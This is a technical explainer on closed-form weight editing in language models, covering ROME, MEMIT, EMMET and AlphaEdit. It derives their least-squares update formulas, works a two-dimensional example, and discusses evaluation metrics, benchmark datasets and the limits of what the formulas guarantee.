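# Limits of linear closed-form weight edits for changing model behaviour reliably

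## What a closed-form weight edit is and how it is tested

A closed-form weight edit changes a neural network's behaviour by replacing one of its weight matrices with the solution to an equation. A weight matrix is a table of numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs. Ordinary training adjusts these matrices in many small steps, each slightly improving the network's answers on example data. A closed-form edit directly computes the matrix that returns a desired new output while changing the other outputs as little as possible, in the least-squares sense. Researchers have used the technique mostly to change single facts in language models, which are programs that predict how a text continues.

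*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes an edit that made GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by changing one matrix. Prompted for the tower's location, the edited model answered Rome. The edit also affected other prompts, which is stronger evidence because almost any method can make a model repeat one sentence. Prompted only with "What is the Eiffel Tower?", the model called it the symbol of Rome, and when it had to continue a sentence about what stands across from the tower, it produced St. Peter's Basilica. A rival edit, which trained the same fact into a different part of the network, got the first sentence right but then described the tower as a symbol of France.

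Retraining a large model to add a new fact is very expensive, and fine-tuning (further training on a small amount of new data) tends to damage what the model already had. Meng and colleagues measured this on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. Plain fine-tuning of one layer taught the model every new fact, and it passed 96.6% of tests with reworded prompts, but it passed only 10.3% of tests on neighbouring subjects, whose answers should not have changed. Capping the size of the weight changes raised the score on neighbouring subjects to 78.6% but lost most of the benefit on reworded prompts, where the score fell to 47.9%. Their formula-based method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), scored 99.1% on reworded prompts and 78.9% on neighbouring subjects.

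Closed-form edits can be slower than fine-tuning when many facts are changed, which weakens the case for using them to save time. One ROME edit took about two seconds on GPT-2 XL. But *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports that editing 10,000 facts in GPT-J took about twelve hours with ROME and seven and a half with its successor MEMIT, compared with half an hour for fine-tuning. Most of MEMIT's time went into a gradient-descent search for the vector that each edit should write, so even a "closed-form" edit includes a trained component. The formula's main advantage is precision, because it contains an explicit term for everything that should stay the same.

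### The memory inside a feed-forward block

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. Each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result back to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

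Every layer makes two such additions. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector at "Tower" can take in the "Eiffel" before it. The feed-forward block works on each token separately and consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Leaving out some normalisation, its output for a vector $h$ is

$$m = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}\,h).$$

The first matrix expands the vector, typically to four times its width. The function $\sigma$ then suppresses negative entries, and the second matrix returns the result to the original width so that it can be added to the residual stream.

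Feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, but for some years their purpose was largely unexplained. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that each row of the first matrix is a key that detects some pattern in the text so far, and the matching row of the second matrix is a value that the block adds when the pattern occurs. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and gave graduate students the 25 text fragments that triggered each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. Some patterns were shallow, such as fragments ending in the word "substitutes", and others were about meaning, such as fragments about television shows. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still starts from this account.

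ROME uses the words "key" and "value" differently, which often causes confusion. Its key is the whole vector that enters the second matrix, and its value is the whole vector that comes out. The whole second matrix is the memory, and single rows have no special role. In the Eiffel Tower edit, the key is the input to $W_{out}$ at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", and the value is what $W_{out}$ adds to the residual stream there. The edit changes $W_{out}$ so that the same key produces a new value. MEMIT and its successors use the words as ROME does.

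### From associative memories to ROME and MEMIT

The idea of using a matrix as a memory dates to 1972, when Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson described it in separate papers. Adding $v k^T$ to the matrix stores a value $v$ under a key $k$ of length one. Multiplying the matrix by $k$ then returns $v$ exactly if every other stored key is perpendicular to $k$, because the other terms are zero.

At most $N$ keys with $N$ entries can be mutually perpendicular, though, and the keys in a real network overlap. If the key for the Louvre has an overlap (dot product) of 0.3 with the key for the Eiffel Tower, adding a change $\delta$ under the tower's key also adds $0.3\,\delta$ to the value retrieved for the Louvre, which moves that value towards Rome. Kohonen gave up exact recall and chose the matrix that minimises the total squared error, $\sum_i \lVert v_i - W k_i \rVert^2$, over all stored pairs.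 This limits the interference but does not remove it.

In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) moved from building such a memory to overwriting one entry in an already trained image generator. They minimised the squared error on the old pairs while requiring one chosen key to return a new value exactly. The solution changes the matrix along a single direction, which depends on the chosen key and on statistics of all the keys. With this method, a model of church scenes drew treetops in place of the tops of towers, and a model of horses drew them wearing hats. The user supplied one pasted example and marked a few similar places in other images. The method was not yet fully closed-form, because the layers contained further nonlinear steps after the matrix. Bau and colleagues therefore still had to run an optimisation, confined to the direction given by the linear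 formula. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) then applied the approach to image classifiers.

Language models don't have this obstacle, because nothing nonlinear stands between the second feed-forward matrix and the residual stream. The constrained problem therefore has an exact solution, and ROME is that solution for a single fact. MEMIT writes thousands of facts at once, spreads them over several layers, and replaces the hard constraint with a compromise between new and old pairs. AlphaEdit, a later method, restricts the change to input directions that ordinary text hardly uses. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge and wrote that they did not intend it for large-scale use, but most of the later literature has treated it as the start of a practical technology.

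### What counts as a successful edit

These methods treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris), and an edit replaces the object. Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalisation is how often it also gives the new answer to reworded versions of that prompt. Locality is how often the model's answers to prompts outside the edit stay the same. Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* that the names of these measures vary between papers.

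| Measure | Also called | Example prompt after the edit | Answer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Reliability, success rate | The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of | Rome |
| Generalisation | Generality, paraphrase score | Which city would you visit to see the Eiffel Tower? | Rome |
| Locality | Specificity, neighbourhood score | The Louvre is located in the city of | Paris |

Papers measure locality in two ways. *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs* (Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues, 2025) defines it as agreement with the unedited model, whether or not that model's answers are correct. Other papers count correct answers, so a low score may reflect what the model didn't know before editing. In one of the MEMIT tests, GPT-J answered 27.0% of the unrelated questions correctly before any edit and 26.6% after 10,000 edits with MEMIT, a drop of only 0.4 percentage points.

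None of the three measures covers longer text. After fine-tuning on 10,000 facts, GPT-J passed 99.4% of efficacy tests, but its fluency score, which measures how varied its writing is, fell from 622 to 294. A model with a score that low repeats itself constantly, so careful papers also report fluency.

Most of the prompts come from two datasets. One is CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for the ROME paper. Each of its 21,919 records specifies an edit to a false fact, because a model may already assign some probability to a true one, which would make the edit look easier than it is. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The record includes two reworded prompts and ten neighbourhood prompts about other organisations that are in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. The neighbours are chosen to be close to the subject because their keys are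 the most likely to overlap with the edited one. Some of the reworded prompts start with an irrelevant sentence, which makes them a harder test than a plain paraphrase.

ZsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, is an older set of questions and answers that researchers adapted for editing. Its edits insert true facts, such as that the Panzer 58 tank dates from 1958. Its locality questions come from anywhere in the dataset (the tank's record includes a question about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended). Meng and colleagues found that these questions were poor at detecting damage. Every method they tried scored between 23% and 25%, including methods that did badly on CounterFact's neighbours. Both datasets remain standard, and *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) used them to recheck AlphaEdit on newer models.

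### Two scoring rules that do not mix

The two common rules for judging whether an edit worked can give different results. CounterFact papers have traditionally counted an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one. The other rule requires the new answer to be the model's top output. If an edit from "Paris" to "Rome" leaves "Rome" with a probability of 2%, "Paris" with 1% and "France" with 30%, it succeeds under the first rule and fails under the second. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) explains that ZsRE records contain no old answer to compare with, so papers score that dataset by how well the output matches the target. A single paper can therefore use different rules in different tables.

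The comparison rule also does not measure how narrowly an edit passes. MEND, which trains a second network to predict weight changes, passed 65.4% of CounterFact's reworded prompts in GPT-2 XL, but the new answer's probability was on average only 12 percentage points higher than the old one's. ROME's average margin on the same prompts was 63 points.

Under the comparison rule, a model whose probabilities have turned to noise still scores about 50%, because it picks the right one of two answers about half the time. That score is easy to mistake for a result. In the MEMIT experiments, Meng and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-J 10,000 times in a row. On CounterFact, the damaged model scored 50.2% for efficacy, 50.4% for generalisation and 50.2% for locality. On ZsRE, where the answer had to be the top output, the same procedure gave 21.0%, 19.6% and 0.9%. The summary score for CounterFact, a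 harmonic mean of the three measures, is even more misleading. It was 50.3 for the damaged model and 22.4 for the unedited model, which fails the efficacy tests because it still holds the true facts.

Recent work has moved towards stricter tests but has not settled on one. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) defines both rules. *SUIT* (2025) reports scores from generated text in its main table and the comparison scores in an appendix. *Moir* (2026) adds a partial-credit variant, which measures the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when it is given the answer's earlier tokens.

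Scores computed with different rules are not comparable. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a locality of 11.3% on CounterFact after 1,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, using the top-output rule. The MEMIT paper reports 73.7% after 10,000 edits to GPT-J, using the comparison rule. This gap does not show that editing became far worse in four years. The edited Qwen model still scored 72.5% on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, which a badly damaged model would not do.

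### All at once or one after another

How many edits a model can take depends on how they are applied. Batch editing solves for many edits together, starting from the original weights. Sequential editing applies each edit to the weights left by the previous one, and mixed schemes apply one batch after another. Sequential editing is closer to practical use, since corrections arrive over time, but it damages the model much more. Liu and colleagues found that batch editing of a Llama 3 model still worked at 10,000 facts, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit, applied one fact at a time, had both failed after 2,000, and the model's general language ability had declined as well. Researchers call this loss of general ability model collapse.

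Sequential scores also depend on whether the model is tested after each edit on only the newest edit or on all edits so far. Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Dual Facets*, made 100 ROME edits in a row to LLaMA-2-7B, using ZsRE questions. The model scored 93.3% on the newest edit but 52.3% on all edits so far, so reporting only the first figure can hide how much the model has forgotten.

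Tests need to address three questions. First, how many edits can a model take, in a batch or in sequence, before it loses the edits or its general ability? Second, how far does each edit extend to related statements? With MEMIT, "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" have to be treated as two separate edits. Third, can the same formula change anything other than a fact? A moral judgement, for example, has no subject's name at which to read the key. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME to such judgements using the last token of the phrase describing the action instead, but the theory of associative memories doesn't guarantee that a model stores moral judgements there.

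## How ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit compute the new weights

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit each solve a least-squares problem for a change to a weight matrix, so one calculation covers all three. They all use the current matrix, the keys of the subjects to edit, a target vector for each key, and statistics of the keys that ordinary text produces. They differ in how strictly they enforce the target vectors and in how they penalise side effects.

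### Measuring the side effects

Let $W$ be the current matrix, $k$ the key at the last token of the subject's name, and $v$ the target vector, which gradient descent finds before the formula is applied. The current output for this key is $Wk$, so the residual is $r = v - Wk$. An edit replaces $W$ with $W + \Delta$, and the new output equals $v$ exactly when $\Delta k = r$.

Many matrices $\Delta$ satisfy $\Delta k = r$. In GPT-2 XL, a key $k$ has 6,400 entries, so each row of $\Delta$ contains 6,400 numbers, but the equation imposes only one condition on each row. The editing methods use the remaining freedom to preserve the model's other behaviour.

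For any other key $x$, the edit changes the returned value by $\Delta x$. Averaging the squared length of this change over ordinary text gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta x \rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Delta\, C\, \Delta^T), \qquad C = \mathbb{E}[x x^T],$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and $C$ is the key covariance. The left side is what an editor wants to keep small, and this section calls it the disturbance. The right side shows that $C$ alone is enough to compute it. An editor therefore doesn't need a list of everything the layer stores, which is fortunate, because nobody has one.

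$C$ is uncentred, meaning the average key is not subtracted before multiplying. If it were centred, an edit could shift the value of the average key, and with it the value of nearly every token, without any penalty in the objective.

To estimate $C$ for ROME, Meng and colleagues ran random Wikipedia articles through the model and collected 100,000 keys, taken from every token in the text and not only from subject names. "Preserved knowledge" in these methods therefore means the layer's typical activity on encyclopaedia text rather than a set of verified facts.

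### ROME fits one key exactly

ROME looks for the change with the smallest disturbance among all those that hit the target:

$$\min_\Delta \ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta k = r.$$

The standard way to solve such a problem is to add the constraint to the objective with a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers and set the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero. This gives $\Delta C = \Lambda k^T$, and so $\Delta = \Lambda k^T C^{-1}$. Putting this back into $\Delta k = r$ gives $\Lambda = r / (k^T C^{-1} k)$. The result is

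$$\Delta_{\text{ROME}} = \frac{r\, k^T C^{-1}}{k^T C^{-1} k}.$$

Meng and colleagues derived the formula slightly differently, by assuming that training had already left $W$ as the best least-squares fit to some set of stored pairs. The unknown old values then cancel out of the algebra. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) requires only that the new matrix reproduce the old one's outputs. This gives the same formula without relying on a claim about training that would be hard to verify.

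Multiplying the update by another key $x$ shows how the edit spreads:

$$\Delta_{\text{ROME}}\, x = r \cdot \frac{k^T C^{-1} x}{k^T C^{-1} k}.$$

The edit moves every value in the layer along the direction of $r$, by an amount that varies with the key. A simple associative memory sets that amount by the plain overlap between the two keys. ROME first multiplies the key by $C^{-1}$, which divides its component along each principal direction of $C$ by the mean squared size of ordinary keys along that direction. Overlap therefore counts for much less in directions that ordinary keys use heavily than in directions they rarely use.

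The quantity $s = k^T C^{-1} k$ measures how unusual the edited key is. Substituting ROME's update into the disturbance gives $\lVert r \rVert^2 / s$, so editing an unusual key disturbs other values less than editing an ordinary one. The average of $s$ over the sampled keys equals the number of entries in a key, because $\mathbb{E}[x^T C^{-1} x] = \mathrm{tr}(C^{-1}C)$. In GPT-2 XL this average is 6,400. Editing a key with that value of $s$ changes other values by a root-mean-square of only one-eightieth of the length of $r$, which is a large part of why a single edit can do so little harm.

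### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that keys have only two entries and that

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In ordinary text, the first entry (the busy direction) typically has values around 10, and the second (the quiet direction) has values around 1. The edited key has the same size in both directions.

Here $C^{-1}k = (0.01, 1)$ and $s = 1.01$. ROME's update is therefore $r$ times the row $(0.0099, 0.990)$, which puts nearly all of the change into the quiet direction. The update hits the target exactly because the two entries add up to 1. The disturbance is $(100 \times 0.0099^2 + 0.990^2)\lVert r \rVert^2 \approx 0.99\lVert r \rVert^2$.

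Without $C$, the edit would be the smallest matrix that fits the target exactly, $r k^T / (k^T k)$, which is $r$ times $(0.5, 0.5)$. Half of this change lies in the busy direction, so the disturbance rises to $100 \times 0.25 + 0.25 = 25.25$ times $\lVert r \rVert^2$, about 25 times as much as with ROME.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* gives the unweighted formula as ROME's and replaces $C$ in MEMIT's formula with a multiple of the identity matrix. It concludes that neither method has an explicit term for preserving other knowledge, but both original papers contain that term. The error is in the study's background section and does not affect its measurements of AlphaEdit, but code written from its equations would implement a considerably more destructive method than ROME or MEMIT.

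The example also shows that an edit is inherently hard when its key lies entirely in the busy direction. If the key were $(1, 0)$, $s$ would fall to 0.01 and ROME's disturbance would rise to $100\,\lVert r \rVert^2$. The formula would still return the best available update, but even that update would cause a large disturbance.

### MEMIT balances new values against old ones

A batch of edits has many keys and residuals. Let $K_1$ be the matrix whose columns are the new keys, $V_1$ the matrix of their target vectors, and $R = V_1 - W K_1$ the matrix of residuals. MEMIT drops the demand for an exact fit and minimises a sum of two errors:

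$$\min_\Delta \ \lVert \Delta K_1 - R \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^T).$$

The first term is how far the edits miss their targets, and the second is the disturbance, weighted by a number $\lambda$ that the user chooses. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta(\lambda C + K_1 K_1^T) = R K_1^T$, and therefore

$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = R K_1^T \left(\lambda C + K_1 K_1^T\right)^{-1}.$$

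The factor $R K_1^T$ stores the residuals under their keys, as in a classical associative memory. The inverse then corrects for interference. Its $\lambda C$ term shrinks the change along directions common among keys from ordinary text, and its $K_1 K_1^T$ term corrects for overlaps among the new keys.

For a single edit, the formula simplifies in a way that makes its relation to ROME plain:

$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = \frac{s}{\lambda + s}\ \Delta_{\text{ROME}}.$$

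When MEMIT makes a single edit to one layer, its weight change is a scaled-down version of ROME's. In the two-dimensional example, with $s = 1.01$, the MEMIT edit achieves 50% of the desired change at $\lambda = 1$ and 91% at $\lambda = 0.1$. The disturbance is multiplied by the square of that fraction, which reduces it to $0.25\,\lVert r \rVert^2$ at $\lambda = 1$ and $0.82\,\lVert r \rVert^2$ at $\lambda = 0.1$.

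Meng and colleagues report that a typical value of $\lambda$ is 15,000, which is far larger than the numbers in the example. $C$ is an average over keys, while the error on the new edits is a sum, so this setting gives ordinary text the weight of 15,000 keys and each new edit the weight of one. Real keys also have far larger values of $s$ than those in the example. For GPT-2 XL, where $\lambda$ is usually set to 20,000, an edit to one layer would give a key with the average $s$ of 6,400 only 24% of its residual.

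MEMIT normally spreads each edit over several layers, which makes up some of the shortfall from the target value. To compare the two objectives directly, Gupta and colleagues restricted MEMIT to a single layer and tested it against a stabilised version of ROME, making 1,000 CounterFact edits one at a time with each method. On GPT-2 XL the two performed almost identically. Both passed 97.9% of the tests with reworded prompts, and they passed 75.3% and 75.2% of those on neighbouring subjects. The results were this close either because the keys of named subjects are much more unusual than the average token's, or because the model switches to the new answer well before the value reaches its target.

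ROME and MEMIT did differ on Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. MEMIT passed 91.7% of tests with reworded prompts, compared with 96.7% for ROME, but it passed 82.8% of tests on neighbours, compared with ROME's 80.8%. This is consistent with the scaling factor, which should make the edit weaker and reduce its side effects.

### EMMET fits a whole batch exactly

ROME's exact constraint also works for many facts at once. Gupta and colleagues derived this version and named it EMMET (Equality-constrained Mass Model Editing in a Transformer). It minimises the disturbance subject to $\Delta K_1 = R$, and the same steps as for ROME lead to

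$$\Delta_{\text{EMMET}} = R \left(K_1^T C^{-1} K_1\right)^{-1} K_1^T C^{-1}.$$

With a single key, the matrix in brackets shrinks to the number $s$ and the formula becomes ROME's.

The formula requires two matrices to be invertible. $C$ is invertible if the sample contains at least as many linearly independent keys as a key has entries. Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 entries, so a sample of 100,000 keys is normally enough. The bracketed matrix is invertible only if the edited keys are linearly independent. Two new facts about the same subject can violate this condition, because ROME computes its key from the subject's name alone, and no matrix can map one key to two different values. MEMIT doesn't require an exact fit, so it would return a value between the two.

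Gupta and colleagues did not find true failures of this kind to be a problem. They did find that the bracketed matrix was often ill-conditioned, so that tiny rounding errors grew into large ones, and they added $\alpha = 0.1$ to its diagonal to keep the computation stable. This repair has a consequence that is easy to miss. By a standard matrix identity, which Liu and colleagues also use in relating the methods to one another,

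$$R\left(K_1^T C^{-1} K_1 + \alpha I\right)^{-1} K_1^T C^{-1} = R K_1^T \left(\alpha C + K_1 K_1^T\right)^{-1}.$$

The right side is MEMIT's formula with $\lambda = \alpha$, so the stabilised EMMET is MEMIT with a preservation weight of 0.1 on the same $C$, and is no longer an exact method. This equivalence probably explains much of the close agreement that Gupta and colleagues found between the two methods in large batches.

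### AlphaEdit confines the change to quiet directions

MEMIT discourages weight changes in directions where the preserved keys have large components, and *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes forbidding them. Let $K_0$ be the matrix of preserved keys. If $\Delta K_0 = 0$, then $(W + \Delta)K_0 = W K_0$, so the layer's output for every preserved key is unchanged, however large $\Delta$ is. The rows of such a $\Delta$ lie in what Fang and colleagues call the null space of $K_0$, the set of directions perpendicular to all the preserved keys.

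To find these directions, AlphaEdit decomposes $K_0 K_0^T$, which is the key covariance apart from a constant factor. This takes much less computation than decomposing $K_0$, which has 100,000 columns, and the two matrices have the same left null space. (If $x^T K_0 K_0^T = 0$, then $\lVert K_0^T x \rVert^2 = x^T K_0 K_0^T x = 0$.) The decomposition yields a set of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how large the preserved keys' components are along it. AlphaEdit collects the directions with negligible eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix $\hat{U}$ and forms the projector $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^T$. Multiplying $\Delta$ by $P$ removes everything outside those directions. The projector doesn't depend on the edits, so it only has to be computed once for each layer of a model.

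ROME and EMMET require $C$ to be invertible, which means it has no zero eigenvalues. With 100,000 sampled keys and only a few thousand dimensions, the exact null space will normally contain only the zero vector, so the theorem, read strictly, would permit no edits. Fang and colleagues note that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero and treat every eigenvalue below a cutoff of 0.01 as zero. This makes the guarantee approximate. If the cutoff $\tau$ is applied to the eigenvalues of $C$, the disturbance is at most $\tau \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$, which is small as long as $\Delta$ is not large.

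The effect of the cutoff also depends on whether the code decomposes a sum over keys or an average. A sum over 100,000 keys has eigenvalues 100,000 times those of the average, so the same cutoff of 0.01 can admit very different numbers of directions. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that only a few dozen directions exceeded the default cutoff in Llama 3, which leaves the projector close to the identity matrix.

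With the projector in place, AlphaEdit drops MEMIT's preservation term and adds two others. One limits the size of the update. The other protects earlier edits, whose keys form the matrix $K_p$:

$$\min_\Delta \ \lVert \Delta P K_1 - R \rVert^2 + \mu \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p \rVert^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero, and using the fact that projecting twice is the same as projecting once, gives the change that AlphaEdit adds to the weights:

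$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R K_1^T P \left(K_p K_p^T P + K_1 K_1^T P + \mu I\right)^{-1}.$$

Fang and colleagues set $\mu$ to 1, while later papers leave it as a free parameter. *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses $\lambda$ in both AlphaEdit's formula and MEMIT's. The shared letter is misleading because $\lambda$ multiplies $C$ in MEMIT and the identity matrix in AlphaEdit, so a good value for one can't be used to choose a value for the other.

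In the two-dimensional example, AlphaEdit with a cutoff between 1 and 100 removes the busy direction from the update. As $\mu$ approaches zero, the update approaches $r$ times $(0, 1)$, so the whole edit lies in the quiet direction. The disturbance is $1.00\,\lVert r \rVert^2$, slightly more than ROME's $0.99\,\lVert r \rVert^2$, which is the smallest possible for an exact fit. A lower average disturbance for a single exact edit therefore can't explain any advantage AlphaEdit has over ROME. For the hard key $(1, 0)$, which lies wholly in the busy direction, AlphaEdit makes no change.

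The term for earlier edits can also weaken a new edit. If $\mu = 1$ and the model has had no previous edits, the edit at $(1, 1)$ achieves half of the desired change. If an earlier edit used a key with the same quiet component, the new edit achieves only a third, because both use the single direction that the projector leaves open. A real layer has thousands of quiet directions, so this effect builds up slowly.

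Fang and colleagues derive this term by assuming that $W K_p = V_p$, meaning that every earlier edit reached its target exactly. This is not quite true, because the size penalty makes edits fall short. The term preserves the values that the model currently returns for the earlier keys, including any shortfall, and does not move them closer to their original targets.

### One objective with different penalties

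All four updates come from minimising a single expression,

$$\lVert \Delta K_1 - R \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Delta M \Delta^T), \quad \text{with solution} \quad \Delta = R K_1^T (M + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}.$$

The matrix $M$ sets the penalty for changing the weights in each direction, and the methods differ only in their choice of $M$. In the table, $C_{\text{busy}}$ is the part of $C$ that lies above AlphaEdit's cutoff.

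| Method | Penalty matrix $M$ | Fit to the new values |
|---|---|---|
| ROME (one key) and EMMET (many keys) | $\lambda C$, with $\lambda$ approaching zero | Exact |
| MEMIT | $\lambda C$ | Partial |
| AlphaEdit | $\mu I + K_p K_p^T + \eta\, C_{\text{busy}}$, with $\eta$ growing without limit | Partial, using quiet directions only |

ROME, which has an exact constraint, is the limiting case in which the preservation penalty vanishes. As $\lambda$ shrinks toward zero, the new edits take absolute priority, and $C$ only determines which of the many exact solutions is chosen. In the example, that choice accounts for the whole difference between a disturbance of 0.99 and one of 25.25.

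Liu and colleagues put separate weights on the two errors and derived the methods by letting one of the weights grow without limit. An infinite weight on the new edits gives ROME and EMMET. An infinite weight on preservation gives a rule resembling AlphaEdit's, but their proof assumes that there are no more preserved keys than entries in a key, and the usual sample of 100,000 violates this assumption. When $C$ has an inverse, the update shrinks to zero as MEMIT's $\lambda$ goes to infinity (at $\lambda = 100$ the example edit achieves 1% of the desired change). The limit is AlphaEdit only if the infinite penalty applies to the directions above the cutoff and the rest are not penalised, as in the table.

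MEMIT penalises changes in each direction in proportion to how much ordinary text uses that direction. AlphaEdit instead blocks all changes in directions whose eigenvalues are above a cutoff, and applies the same basic penalty $\mu$ to every direction below it, whether the eigenvalue is just under the cutoff or almost zero. Neither method is obviously right, because AlphaEdit's cutoff fully protects the directions ordinary text uses most but ignores the information in $C$ about the rest.

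The penalty on earlier edits can be added to any of the methods. Fang and colleagues include it in their formula for MEMIT in sequential editing, as the term $K_p K_p^T$ alongside $C$, although the original MEMIT formula has no such term. Liu and colleagues test MEMIT with and without it. Results labelled "MEMIT" can therefore come from different formulas, and the difference is large for long sequences of edits.

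### What the formulas guarantee

The algebra guarantees that no other change to the matrix that fits the new keys equally well disturbs the sampled keys less on average than the one ROME, EMMET or MEMIT computes. AlphaEdit instead guarantees no change along the directions it removes and a limited change elsewhere.

These statements are about an average, so they don't rule out large changes to unusual inputs. The table shows the example updates applied to two keys that the edit was not meant to affect. The first, $(10, 0)$, is a typical key in the busy direction. The second, $(0, 5)$, is a rare key that is five times the usual size in the quiet direction.

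| Update | Share of desired change | Disturbance, in units of $\lVert r \rVert^2$ | Change at $(10, 0)$ | Change at $(0, 5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 100% | 25.25 | $5.0\,r$ | $2.5\,r$ |
| ROME | 100% | 0.99 | $0.10\,r$ | $4.95\,r$ |
| MEMIT, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 91% | 0.82 | $0.09\,r$ | $4.50\,r$ |
| MEMIT, $\lambda = 1$ | 50% | 0.25 | $0.05\,r$ | $2.49\,r$ |
| AlphaEdit, $\mu$ near 0 | 100% | 1.00 | $0$ | $5.0\,r$ |

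ROME disturbs the typical key about fifty times less than the unweighted update does, but it disturbs the rare key about twice as much, and AlphaEdit disturbs the rare key slightly more still. This is inherent in the approach, which lowers the average disturbance by shifting the change onto keys that are rare in ordinary text. If the model later meets many inputs of a kind that the Wikipedia sample barely covered, such as computer code or informal dialogue, the guarantee doesn't apply to them. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* similarly notes that AlphaEdit computes its null space once, from a fixed sample, so its protection extends only to what that sample covers.

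The formulas also account only for the output of the layer they edit. If that output stayed the same for every token, everything after it would stay the same too. But the approximate methods leave small changes, and because the later layers are nonlinear, a small change might fade or might change the model's answer. $C$ does not measure which will happen. When a method edits several layers, each edit also changes the keys that reach the next edited layer. MEMIT partly handles this by editing the layers from the bottom up and recomputing the new keys after each step.

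Finally, the objective does not represent meaning. ROME's key depends on the subject, not the question, so the edited matrix adds the same $r$ whenever the model reads "Eiffel Tower", whether the sentence goes on to ask about its city, height or architect. Only the choice of target vector can keep those other answers intact. The objective also weights harmless and harmful changes equally if their vectors are equally long and their keys equally common. Under those conditions, a slight shift in how the model continues after a comma counts as much as a shift that makes it place the Louvre in Rome.

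The reproducibility study's measurements fit this reading. After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3, made in batches of 100, accuracy on unrelated ZsRE questions went from 31.9% to 32.9%. On CounterFact prompts about neighbouring subjects, the model preferred the correct answer in 89.5% of cases before the edits and 69.0% after. The input directions that distinguish the Eiffel Tower from ordinary text are probably much the same as those that distinguish the Louvre, and a projection onto rarely used inputs still lets the edit act along those directions.

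## Choosing the layer and the target vector

The update formulas need a layer, a key and a target vector, which researchers must obtain by other means. They compute the target vector by gradient descent through the rest of the network. They choose the layer, and the word at which to read the key, from experiments on the model's activations or by trial and error. Whether an edit works can depend on these choices, because the formula writes any target vector with the same precision, even a bad one.

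### Searching for the target vector

In ROME, the search runs the model on the edit prompt but replaces the feed-forward block's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector $z$. Meng and colleagues then adjust $z$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \beta\, D_{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\Vert\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big).$$

Here $p$ is the edit prompt, $o^*$ is the new answer, and $P_z$ gives the model's probabilities with $z$ in place. The weights stay fixed during the search. The left-hand term falls as the new answer becomes more probable. Each $x_j$ is a short text generated by the model and placed before the prompt so that $z$ works in more than one context. The right-hand term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises changes in the model's predictions on the prompt $p'$, which is the subject's name followed by "is a". This discourages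 a vector that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by making it treat the Eiffel Tower as something other than a tower.

No formula gives the best $z$, because the loss depends on all the later layers, which are nonlinear. The search for $z$ therefore runs for up to 20 steps, stopping early if the loss falls to 0.05. If the drift penalty is near zero, a loss of 0.05 means the new answer has a probability of about 95%. As Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) note in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, models often give much less than full probability even to answers they get right, so an edited fact can end up with a higher probability than the facts around it.

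The penalty covers only one prompt per subject, and drift still occurs. After ROME changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL described the game as a long-standing standard for Microsoft Office.

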